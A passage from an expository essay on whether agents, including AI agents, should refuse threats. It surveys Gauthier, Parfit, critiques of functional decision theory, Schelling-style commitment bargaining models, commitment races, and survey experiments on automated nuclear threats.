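Philosophers debated step 5 long before anyone applied it to AI, though mostly from the threatener's side. They asked whether a government could rationally carry out a nuclear retaliation that would achieve nothing once deterrence had failed. A target with a policy of refusal faces a similar problem, because it adopted the policy hoping never to have to act on it.

The philosopher David Gauthier defended retaliation in a 1984 article. According to MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier held at the time that it is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises one's expected utility, and that it is then rational to carry the intention out, even if doing so makes things worse. David Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied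 that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it required.

Ten years later he withdrew this defence in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), which compares two stories about farmers. In one, a farmer wants help with her harvest and offers to help her neighbour in return a week later. She is about to retire to Florida, so once her own crops are in she has nothing to gain by keeping her word. But her neighbour will help only if her assurance is sincere, and even after returning the help she is better off than if she had harvested alone. Gauthier concludes that keeping her word is rational.

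In the other story, two farmers maintain a lane together and one of them plans to stop. The other threatens to let the lane decay if he does. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she ends up with no usable lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone. She would have done better not to threaten him. Under Gauthier's new test, carrying out a commitment is rational only if it still leaves the agent better off than making no commitment would have. Assurances usually pass this test, unlike most failed threats. In his earlier theory, Gauthier had judged a threat only by whether it was a good bet when the agent made it. He now thought this ignored the fact that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake.

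He allowed an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, and then it is rational to retaliate. But no policy could justify what he called an "apocalyptic" threat, because the harm to the threatener from carrying it out would outweigh anything the policy could gain. He also remarked that a policy of resisting threats might be the rational response to someone who makes them, but he did not develop the idea.

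His two theories differ on what the agent in the patrol example should do. Under the 1984 theory, it should refuse and lose 30 if it could expect to benefit from the policy of refusal when it adopted it. Under the 1994 theory, an agent that meets only one coercer should withdraw, because without the policy it would have lost only 10. An agent that meets many coercers should refuse as long as the policy deters more than two others, to each of which it would have lost 10.

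But if the principal would lose an entire navy because the agent refused, no plausible number of deterred threats would make up for the loss, and the agent should yield. Gauthier's later theory therefore supports refusing many threats but not the most destructive ones. A coercer that knew this would have an incentive to make its threat as destructive as it credibly could.

MacIntosh objects that the 1994 theory oddly implies that people who want above all to reduce harm cannot deter an attack. Their aversion to harm makes it irrational for them to retaliate, and therefore irrational to intend to. He proposes that an agent first change its aims. If it came to value carrying out its commitments for their own sake, doing so would serve its new aims, and the policy and the act would no longer conflict.

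### Parfit's desert island

Derek Parfit thought that Gauthier's original view was mistaken and that Gauthier's revisions did not go far enough. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's characters. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave his neighbour. Her only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, and she can expect this to protect her because he can see that she has changed. But in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

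Parfit accepts that it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but denies that it is rational to keep the coconut. Gauthier once held that if someone acquires a disposition because she reasonably believes it will make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it. He accepted that, on this view, the threat-ignorer must refuse and die. He later added the condition that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so she can rationally hand over the coconut.

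In Parfit's next version of the story, the disposition saved her life some time ago, so acquiring it did make her life go better on balance. A rescue party has just landed, and she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it would still be rational for her to refuse and die. To avoid this result, Gauthier would have to say that a disposition justifies an act only if having it is good for the person at the time. That would let her yield, but it would also let people break promises whenever they could do so secretly and profitably, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

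Gauthier argued that she could reasonably have thought an exception for fatal threats would make her disposition to ignore threats less useful. The bomber can read her character, so he would see the exception and make only fatal threats. Parfit accepts Gauthier's claim for the sake of argument, but says that even if ignoring every threat was the best disposition to have, it can still lead her to act irrationally.

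Parfit adapts from Schelling a second case that makes the same point, but in which the refusal is not fatal. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

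Taking the drug was rational. But if acts are rational whenever they come from a useful disposition, the beatings and the burning were rational too. Gauthier objected that the mad behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber. Parfit replied that the robber might have watched the man take the drug and known what it did, in which case the behaviour achieved nothing.

Parfit concludes that the protection comes from the disposition and that the acts it produces are only side-effects, which one can regret while still thinking the policy was right. This separation is hard to achieve in practice with a software agent, because a coercer who can inspect the agent's code will know if it would yield once threatened. The principal therefore gets the protection only if the agent really would refuse. Parfit could accept all of this, because he does not think that being unable to act otherwise makes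 an act rational. In his view, if the threat-ignorer cannot bring herself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse her from some kinds of criticism, but refusing is still irrational.

### Criticisms of functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections. His *On Functional Decision Theory* imagines someone who would be ruined if an indiscretion became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, which Schwarz calls "insane", since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that neither side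 can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

He also questions the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Suppose that 10,000 agents who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse each encounter the blackmailer, with an error rate of 0.09%. All the payers receive letters and lose $10 million in total. About nine of the refusers receive letters by mistake and lose $9 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but each of those nine would have saved $999,000 by paying.

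A reader of Schwarz's blog argued that agents that refuse threats should be judged by their average results, because the cases in which refusing goes badly are so rare. Schwarz accepted that such agents often do better on average, but he thought it more relevant to ask which theory gives better results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. By that standard, agents that give in to threats do better.

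The refusers' advantage also depends on which other situations they are likely to face. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* starts from a well-known puzzle. A predictor offers a player a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that contains $1,000,000 only if she predicted that the player would leave the transparent box. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

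Schwarz then imagines a demon who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original puzzle. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, but those who would have taken one in the original puzzle get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. A coercer that punished agents for their reputation for refusing threats would likewise leave them worse off for having that policy.

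Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, but admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz sees no reason to call the demon less fair than the original predictor. One reader replied that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while such demons are rare. If so, the case for refusing depends on how common each kind of encounter is.

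In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill, another philosopher, objects to a more basic feature of the theory. He proposes that anyone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. He thinks functional decision theory violates this principle in a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

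Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. If the player's decision procedure chose that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put nothing inside, and the player would have saved $100. As in the blackmail cases, the theory recommends accepting a disaster that the agent can plainly see, because a policy of accepting it would almost always have prevented it.

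Defenders reply that the disaster almost never happens. *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, a forum post defending the theory, points out that taking the left box is the better policy unless the player values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. The decision theorist Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, argued that anyone who describes a decision problem should also explain how agents come to be in it. He would then judge a theory by its expected results over that whole process, including all the players who find an empty box. These replies show that the policy is good. MacAskill can accept that, but he disputes whether someone looking at the bomb should still follow it.

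Another commenter noted that the predictor might work by simulating the player, who then could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Similarly, a coercer might test a copy of an AI agent before threatening the real one. Suppose the agent in the patrol example suspects that it is the copy, and expects that the real agent would withdraw if threatened. If it is the copy, refusing deters the threat and saves the principal 10. If it is the real agent, refusing costs the principal an extra 20. Even under causal decision theory, it should refuse if it is more than two-thirds sure that it is the copy. This assumes that it cares about its principal and not about its own fate. The commenter thought that people do have such selfish concerns but saw no sense in building them into an AI.

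Both critics also doubt that functional decision theory is well defined. An agent using it has to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one. Schwarz points out that this supposition is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows by ordinary logic. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would follow from such suppositions.

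MacAskill adds that people can make predictions without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do well by asking people where they come from. Functional decision theory would seem to treat the link between nationality and choice as only a statistical correlation and ignore it. A blackmailer who chose victims by nationality could therefore succeed against an agent that would have refused one who modelled its reasoning.

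### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are partly answering different questions. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but good players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He suggests using causal decision theory to evaluate acts, dispositions and everything else separately. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who refuses. Parfit takes much the same position, arguing that the ordinary theory of self-interest already implies that people should acquire useful dispositions, and that he and Gauthier disagree only about whether the resulting acts are rational.

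The critics can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 wherever the facts support them, and the dispute is about step 5. That step requires the further principle that an act is rational if it belongs to the best policy. Gauthier and the functional decision theorists find it strange that a theory of rationality should advise people to become irrational by its own standards. Parfit sees nothing wrong with this, because a demon could reward any sort of irrationality without making it rational. Evidence that refusers do better supports the policy but cannot establish the principle. The coconut and $1 blackmail examples are strong reasons to doubt the principle.

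A designer can accept the argument for a policy of refusal without settling this dispute. The designer chooses before the coercer makes its prediction, so the choice can causally affect whether the coercer makes a threat. If coercers are likely to notice the policy and respond to it, the designer should build an agent that refuses, even by causal decision theory. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, but he thinks the answer depends on the agent's environment.

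A designer who installs a policy of refusal after a coercer has committed to a threat is in the same position as the victim, and the policy turns a loss of 10 into a loss of 30. Under causal decision theory, the designer should therefore build an agent that refuses only the coercers its design can still influence.

The designer also has to decide how to make the agent refuse. An agent that follows functional decision theory will refuse because it considers refusal rational, as long as it thinks the coercer's prediction depends on its own decision procedure. Alternatively, the designer can make the agent carry out an earlier plan without deliberating again, which Schwarz calls "binding". He thinks a rational agent might end up following such a plan even where it could not rationally choose the same action on the spot.

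Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. A blackmail victim who is too proud to submit will refuse because he prefers ruin to submitting, much as MacIntosh's agent comes to value keeping its commitments. In the patrol example, the designer would have to lower the value the agent places on conceding by more than 20, so that it would rather lose the boats than withdraw.

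An agent with only slightly more pride than that would still yield if the coercer could credibly threaten a loss of 100. A bound agent would refuse that threat and any larger one, even if the principal stood to lose everything. Gauthier's later theory gives the designer a reason to limit the losses the agent will accept. But a coercer that discovered the limit could threaten a loss just above it, as the bomber could have done if his neighbour had made an exception for fatal threats.

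## Bargaining when one or both sides are committed

An agent with a policy of refusal commits itself in advance so that coercers won't threaten it. But a coercer can also commit to carrying out its threats, perhaps with an automated system of its own. Since the 1950s, economists have studied what happens when one side commits itself and when both do.

### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer just announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000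 to no sale has to accept.

The seller can do the same, and gets $19,000 if he is the first to bind himself to that price. If commitments are absolute and immediately visible, the first firm offer ends the bargaining, because the other side can only accept or reject it.

The patrol example works a little differently. In the table, the target's result comes first and the coercer's second.

| | Agent free to withdraw | Agent bound to refuse |
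|---|---|---|
| **Coercer not bound** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Coercer bound to sink the boats** | −10, +10 | −30, −4 |

Whichever row the coercer chooses, the agent does no better by being bound. Binding itself helps only if it changes the coercer's choice, so a commitment that the coercer can't see or predict in time is useless at best.

Schelling similarly advised potential victims to show obstinacy before the coercer commits itself, because stubbornness does no good once a committed threat has arrived. He mentions police officers whose traffic tickets are numbered and cannot be erased. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening the officer. Some trucks likewise carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock.

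A principal can also bind itself by sending someone else to bargain. Schelling describes giving a representative instructions that are visibly hard to change, or choosing one whose incentives differ from the principal's. For example, a motorist can leave a claim to an insurance company that has a reputation to protect. An AI agent with a fixed policy of refusal resembles the representative with fixed instructions.

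However, the target of a contractual commitment may be able to undo it by paying the third party. The seller in Schelling's example could pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. In the patrol example, the coercer committed itself by depositing a sum worth 6 that it would forfeit if it backed down. Whoever holds the deposit expects to earn nothing from it, because the coercer would sink the boats rather than forfeit it. The agent could therefore pay the holder a small sum to release the coercer, which would then have no reason to carry out the threat. To prevent this, a coercer needs a third party that is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

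### When both sides bind themselves

Schelling next supposed that the two sides bargain by letter, and that a commitment binds the sender once it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both sides may sign before receiving the other's letter, and if their demands are incompatible there is no sale. Each side has to guess whether the other has already signed.

Suppose the coercer in the patrol example cannot tell whether the agent is bound. If the coercer binds itself, it gains 10 if the agent is not bound and loses 4 if the agent is. It should therefore bind itself unless it thinks the chance that the agent is bound is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. At even odds, the coercer would bind itself and have to sink the boats half the time.

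The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a close variant. Two players divide a prize worth 1 and announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each player gets what it asked for and half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each player learns its penalty for backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole prize, and then sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

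The players could avoid this risk by demanding half each, but they may not do so. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of being unable to back down, and that both learn each other's costs after making their demands. One player considers asking for 0.9 while the other asks for 0.5.

- With probability 0.21, the ambitious player is stuck and the other is free. The other gives way, and the ambitious player gets 0.9.
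- With probability 0.09, both are stuck and get nothing.
- With probability 0.7, the ambitious player is free to back down, and can get at least the 0.5 that the other has offered.

A player who demands 0.9 can expect a share of at least 0.539, so it does better than it would by demanding 0.5. The other player can reason in the same way. Dutta proves that if the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone) carries some risk of disagreement. Disagreement was also unavoidable in Crawford's original model when high costs were unlikely. Players make large demands because they expect their opponents to be able to give way.

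The result depends on backing down having either no cost or a prohibitive one. Dutta also considers intermediate costs, which the players observe almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. A greedier demand leaves the opponent with less to gain from conceding, so the opponent holds out more often. This discourages large demands and in many cases eliminates disagreement. An agent that refuses every threat would remove this incentive for moderation, because a coercer would gain nothing by asking it for less.

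In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modelled negotiators who can try to commit themselves at a small cost. If attempts never fail, either one side takes everything or there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts can fail, both sides always try to claim the whole prize, and they end in conflict whenever both attempts succeed.

Suppose that each attempt to commit works 80% of the time, and that two uncommitted sides would split the prize evenly. If its opponent is trying to claim everything, a side that stays flexible gets half when the opponent's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds. If it tries to commit too, it gets the whole prize instead of half in the 16% of cases where its own attempt works and the opponent's fails, which raises its expected share by 0.08. It loses nothing when both attempts succeed, because it would have got nothing anyway. Each side will therefore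 try to commit if the burden of trying is less than 0.08 of the prize, and both will succeed and clash 64% of the time.

If the success rate rises to 99%, the gain from trying to commit falls to about 0.005, but if both sides still find trying worthwhile, they will clash 98% of the time. Trying becomes pointless only when the opponent's attempt is certain to succeed. More reliable ways of committing can therefore make conflict more likely until they become perfectly reliable.

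In this model, a clash is no worse for either side than conceding everything. But in the patrol example, a clash leaves the target 20 worse off than withdrawing, so the agent has no reason to make a commitment that the coercer will not notice. The danger in that example is that the agent commits itself expecting the coercer to notice, and the coercer does not.

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, show that two sides reach a deal immediately if both can commit afresh before each round of offers and each commitment expires when its round ends. The result depends on commitments not lasting. Delegates who return to their principals for new instructions after each failed meeting can bargain this way, but an agent whose principal has bound it permanently can't, unless someone keeps the power to override it.

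People also seem to use commitments more gently than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a proposer and a responder divided €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should have insisted on €10, but most asked for about half. When both players could commit, the proposers also committed to about half, even though in theory committing could only harm them. In the late rounds, the players wasted hardly any of the money.

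Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this behaviour, but an AI agent may not share those motives. The experimenters also made every commitment certain to hold, so they did not test the unreliable commitments that produce conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Often neither side knows whether the other is committed. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this uncertainty by supposing that each side might be an obstinate type, which demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. An ordinary side can pretend to be obstinate for as long as it likes, so each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

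Suppose the target and the coercer are disputing the income from a fishery, which neither can use until they settle. Each demands 0.7 of it, so whoever gives in gets 0.3. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a day, so each day's delay reduces the value of whatever they eventually receive by about a tenth. The coercer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the target is obstinate, and the target thinks there is a 0.05 probability that the coercer is.

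After the first moment, an ordinary side has to be indifferent between giving in now and waiting slightly longer. If it preferred to give in, it would already have done so, and if it preferred to wait, it would not give in. The coercer can get 0.3 by giving in immediately, so it loses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 a day by waiting. If the target gives in first, the coercer gets 0.7 instead, a gain of 0.4. For the expected gain to equal the loss from waiting, the target must give in at a rate of 0.03 ÷ 0.4 = 0.075 a day. The same calculation from the target's side gives the same rate for the coercer.

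In general, if *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two demands and *r*₂ is the second side's discount rate, the first side yields at this rate:

λ₁ = *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) ÷ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)

Each side's rate of yielding depends on how much its *opponent* loses from delay, because in equilibrium each side yields at the rate that keeps its opponent indifferent between yielding and waiting.

Only ordinary types ever yield, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. At a rate of 0.075 a day, the target's reputation for obstinacy would rise from 0.2 to certainty in about 21 days, while the coercer's would take about 40 days to rise from 0.05. In equilibrium, both must reach certainty at the same moment. If the target reached it first, an ordinary coercer would gain nothing by holding out and would give in at once. A target expecting this would stop yielding shortly beforehand, and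 the coercer would no longer be indifferent between yielding and holding out.

The coercer therefore has to catch up at the start, which it does by giving in immediately with probability 0.75, counting ordinary and obstinate coercers together. Obstinate coercers never give in, so all 0.05 of them are in the remaining 0.25. A coercer that doesn't give in immediately is therefore obstinate with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, which gives it the same reputation as the target. From then on each side yields at a rate of 0.075 a day, and after about 21 days only obstinate types are still holding out. With probability 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, both sides are obstinate and never settle.

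The target benefits from its stronger reputation. An ordinary target expects a share of 0.6, while an ordinary coercer expects 0.3. An obstinate target gets only slightly less than an ordinary one, about 0.598, because refusing to yield hurts it only if the coercer is also obstinate. But that small difference depends on a stalemate being worth zero, so the model suits a blockade or a frozen dispute better than the threat to sink the boats, where a target that never yields can lose much more than the prize.

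A reputation for obstinacy also loses its value if the opponent acquires one. If the target's reputation rises to 0.5 and the coercer's stays at 0.05, the coercer gives in immediately with probability 0.9. If the coercer also raises its own to 0.5, perhaps by installing an equally stubborn system, neither side gives in at the start and a quarter of their disputes never end.

A coercer can also improve its position by asking for less. If it demands 0.5 instead of 0.7 and seems equally likely to be obstinate about it, the chance that it has to give in immediately falls from 0.75 to about 0.27. The lower demand makes holding out for 0.7 less attractive to an ordinary target, which gets 0.5 by conceding and would get only 0.2 more if the coercer gave in first.

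Abreu and Gul show that their result does not depend on the exact procedure for making offers, as long as both sides can make them often. Levin (2006) points out in *Bargaining and Reputation* that the outcome in earlier models depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them. If obstinate types are extremely rare on both sides but could make many different demands, delay disappears and the outcome depends on the sides' relative patience. A side that discounts the future twice as fast as its opponent gets half as much.

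The model takes the frequency of obstinate types as given, but designers of AI agents can choose it. Both sides have an incentive to choose more obstinacy than they would want if they could agree on a limit.

### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes a race to make commitments among consequentialists. It uses that word narrowly, for agents that consider only their current options and the consequences, and do not care whether somebody's past malice produced their situation. Such an agent yields to a coercer that has already committed, so each side wants to commit first. Kokotajlo warned that agents that commit too early can cause disasters, and that building AI systems able to modify themselves might start such a race.

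Suppose the agent in the patrol example checks whether the coercer has committed itself before choosing its own policy. If the coercer has, the agent will want to withdraw, and a coercer that expects this will commit itself. The agent might therefore prefer to commit without checking. The coercer has the same reason not to check, because if it found that the agent had already committed, it would have to give up its threat. If both commit without checking, the coercer sinks the boats.

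When two parties bargain by letter, each tries to get its commitment to the other first. AI agents that can predict each other may also race to commit before they have *thought* about each other. If an agent works out what the coercer is going to do, that knowledge could weaken its resolve, even if the coercer has not acted yet. The safest time to commit would then be very early, when the agent knows little about its opponent or the consequences. But it might then misjudge the baseline, or commit itself to a claim that the other side could never accept.

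*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its opponent until it has committed itself. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution could stop the overlap from leading to disaster. The original advice protects an agent from being influenced, but it equally protects an opponent that follows it.

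### Whether it matters who commits first

Defenders of functional decision theory reply that only agents that would yield to a committed coercer need to race to commit first. Under the theory, an agent chooses the best policy, and adopting a policy of refusal earlier does not make it a better policy. If the agent would refuse no matter how early the coercer committed, a coercer that predicts this gains nothing by committing sooner. The agent can then take its time and learn anything it wants about the coercer without weakening its position.

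A policy of refusing works against a coercer that predicts the agent's policy before deciding whether to commit. But the coercer might reason about its own policy in the same way. If it backs off whenever it predicts a refusal, every target has a reason to refuse. It might therefore adopt a policy of making threats and carrying them out whatever it predicts. Like the agent's policy, this one doesn't depend on who moved first. If such a coercer threatens an agent that refuses, it carries out the threat and the boats are sunk.

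Such a coercer gains overall if fewer than five-sevenths of its targets refuse, though a defender could call it foolish for knowingly threatening an agent that will refuse. Like the agent's refusal, the coercer's policy can be worth adopting in advance even though it sometimes leads to a bad result. Each side hopes to keep its own policy and have the other adapt. Using functional decision theory to decide which side should adapt would require knowing how the coercer's policy would differ if the agent's did, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for answering such counterfactual questions.

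An agent committed to refusing threats loses nothing until somebody makes one, whereas an indiscriminate coercer loses 4 every time it meets an agent that refuses. As such agents become more common, fewer coercers should find indiscriminate coercion worthwhile. This is a good reason to expect less extortion in a world where most targets refuse, but the deterrent offers little protection against a coercer that has almost nothing to lose.

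Two agents could follow the same theory and still fight if each takes its own claim to the waters as the baseline and sincerely sees the other as the extortionist. Choosing the right time to commit can't settle that disagreement.

### Automating the coercer's commitment

A coercer can bind itself to a threat by automating the weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. They reasoned that leaders may hesitate to carry out a catastrophic threat when the moment comes, but a computer will not unless someone has programmed it to account for the costs. A real precedent, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

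In three preregistered survey experiments in Britain, respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first, President Putin warned NATO not to launch missile attacks or deploy strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did either. In some versions, Putin still decided whether to launch. In others, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a violation, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was switched on.

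The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about 400 of whom read each explicit version of the threat. After the ambiguous warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automated than when Putin would decide. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing the line when the launch was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide.

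That experiment used strong wording, including a sentence that told respondents a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence and its counterpart and surveyed about 1,060 more people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read all three versions with the revised wording.

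| Response of members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimated chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The explicit threats were more credible than the ambiguous one, but automation added almost nothing to their credibility. However, the members were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation would mean that automation can help a coercer without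 making punishment seem more likely. The evidence is weak because the effect was small and there were only 117 respondents.

Automation also had a drawback for the coercer. In the first experiment, the public put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher when the system was automated. This higher perceived risk may frighten a target into yielding, but it also weakens the coercer's assurance that yielding will prevent an attack. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.

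The scenario was hypothetical, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the threat could count as either deterrence or compellence, since NATO would have had to refrain from attacking but also abandon part of its existing promise to defend Estonia. Intelligence agencies in the scenario had also confirmed the commitment, which a real target might doubt. Most importantly, the respondents were people who could change their minds. Automation might persuade such people to back down, but it would not persuade an agent that always refuses, and the coercer would have made it harder for itself to avoid carrying out the threat.

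## Whether coercers know and respond to a policy of refusal

A policy of refusal deters threats only if coercers learn of it before they act and change their plans in response. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example predicts her victims almost perfectly, but a real coercer has to judge an AI agent from its record, its principal's statements and whatever the coercer can learn about the software. How accurate that judgement has to be depends on how much the agent stands to lose.

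### How accurate the coercer must be

Suppose the coercer reads the target's policy correctly with probability *a*, and threatens only the agents it expects to yield. In the patrol example, it threatens a yielding agent with probability *a*, and that agent loses 10 by withdrawing. It threatens a refusing agent only when it misreads it, with probability 1 − *a*, and that agent loses 30. Refusing is the better policy if

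30(1 − *a*) < 10*a*

so *a* must be above 0.75. If the coercer might as well have tossed a coin, a refusing agent loses 15 on average and a yielding agent loses 5.

Let *P* be the harm of the punishment and *D* the cost of conceding. The condition then becomes

*a* > *P* ÷ (*P* + *D*)

| Harm of punishment, when conceding costs 10 | Accuracy needed for refusal to pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 75% |
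| 90 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |
| 9,990 | 99.9% |

The case for refusal therefore weakens as the threatened harm grows and strengthens as the demand grows. If withdrawing the boats meant a loss of 25 instead of 10, an accuracy of 55% would be enough to justify refusal.

Refusal is better than yielding if coercers threaten refusing agents less than *D*/*P* times as often as they threaten yielding ones. In the patrol example, that means less than a third as often, and refusal breaks even when coercers misread a refusing agent one time in four. The same rule gave a break-even rate of one in three in the earlier calculation for functional decision theory, which assumed that coercers always threaten agents that would yield, whereas here they sometimes spare one by mistake.

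The calculation also assumes that the coercer acts on its reading of whether an agent will refuse, which may not be in its interest. As with the decision to bind itself, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is above five-sevenths. If half of all agents refuse and its readings are 75% accurate, an agent it reads as refusing will refuse 75% of the time, which is just enough to deter it. If only one agent in ten refuses, that figure drops to 25%, because most of the agents it reads as refusing are yielding agents it has misread. It would then do better to ignore its readings and threaten everyone. Its readings would have to be about 96% accurate before it should act on them, so the first few threat-resistant agents have to be much easier to recognise than later ones if they are to deter threats.

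### Secret instructions

A principal can set a policy of refusal by instructing its agent to refuse, but the coercer usually cannot see the instruction. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) concludes that a contract between a principal and an agent does not work as a commitment when the other players cannot observe it, provided two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do its job, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if the principal had played the game itself.

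The patrol example shows why. If the coercer cannot see the agent's instruction, changing it does not affect whether the coercer makes a threat. It affects only what happens after a threat, when yielding leaves the principal 20 better off than refusing. A principal that expects a threat should therefore secretly tell its agent to yield. A coercer that works this out will make the threat and ignore any assurance that the agent has orders to refuse, since a principal whose agent had orders to yield would give the same assurance.

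In another possible equilibrium, coercers all assume that the agent has orders to refuse, so they leave it alone, and the principal has no reason to change orders that do it no harm. But this equilibrium is fragile. If one coercer in a hundred makes threats regardless, secretly switching the orders to "yield" saves the principal an average of 0.2 per encounter, and the other coercers can foresee the switch.

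Katz also found an exception, which he thought would usually apply. When his conditions do not hold, terms that the principal adopted purely to manage incentives or share risk can credibly commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a navy that fears forged orders might stop its agent from withdrawing boats without two officers' signatures. A coercer could guess that this rule exists without seeing it, because a sensible navy would want it anyway. The coercer has no such reason to believe that the navy adopted a rule whose only purpose is to discourage coercers.

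The instruction to refuse also has to stay in place once the threat arrives. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitment in games, says that delegation works as a commitment when the delegate's instructions are irreversible. Most software is easy to change, and a principal about to lose its navy has a strong reason to change it.

### Inspecting an agent's code or weights

A principal could let the coercer examine a software agent's program, which it could not do with a human envoy's mind. How much the coercer would learn depends on how the agent works. A short hand-written rule that blocks any withdrawal after an ultimatum is easy to read and check. But if the agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, the code mostly describes how to multiply numbers together. The policy is spread across billions of weights, which are numbers set by training, and nobody can yet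 tell with confidence from the weights whether the agent has a policy of refusal.

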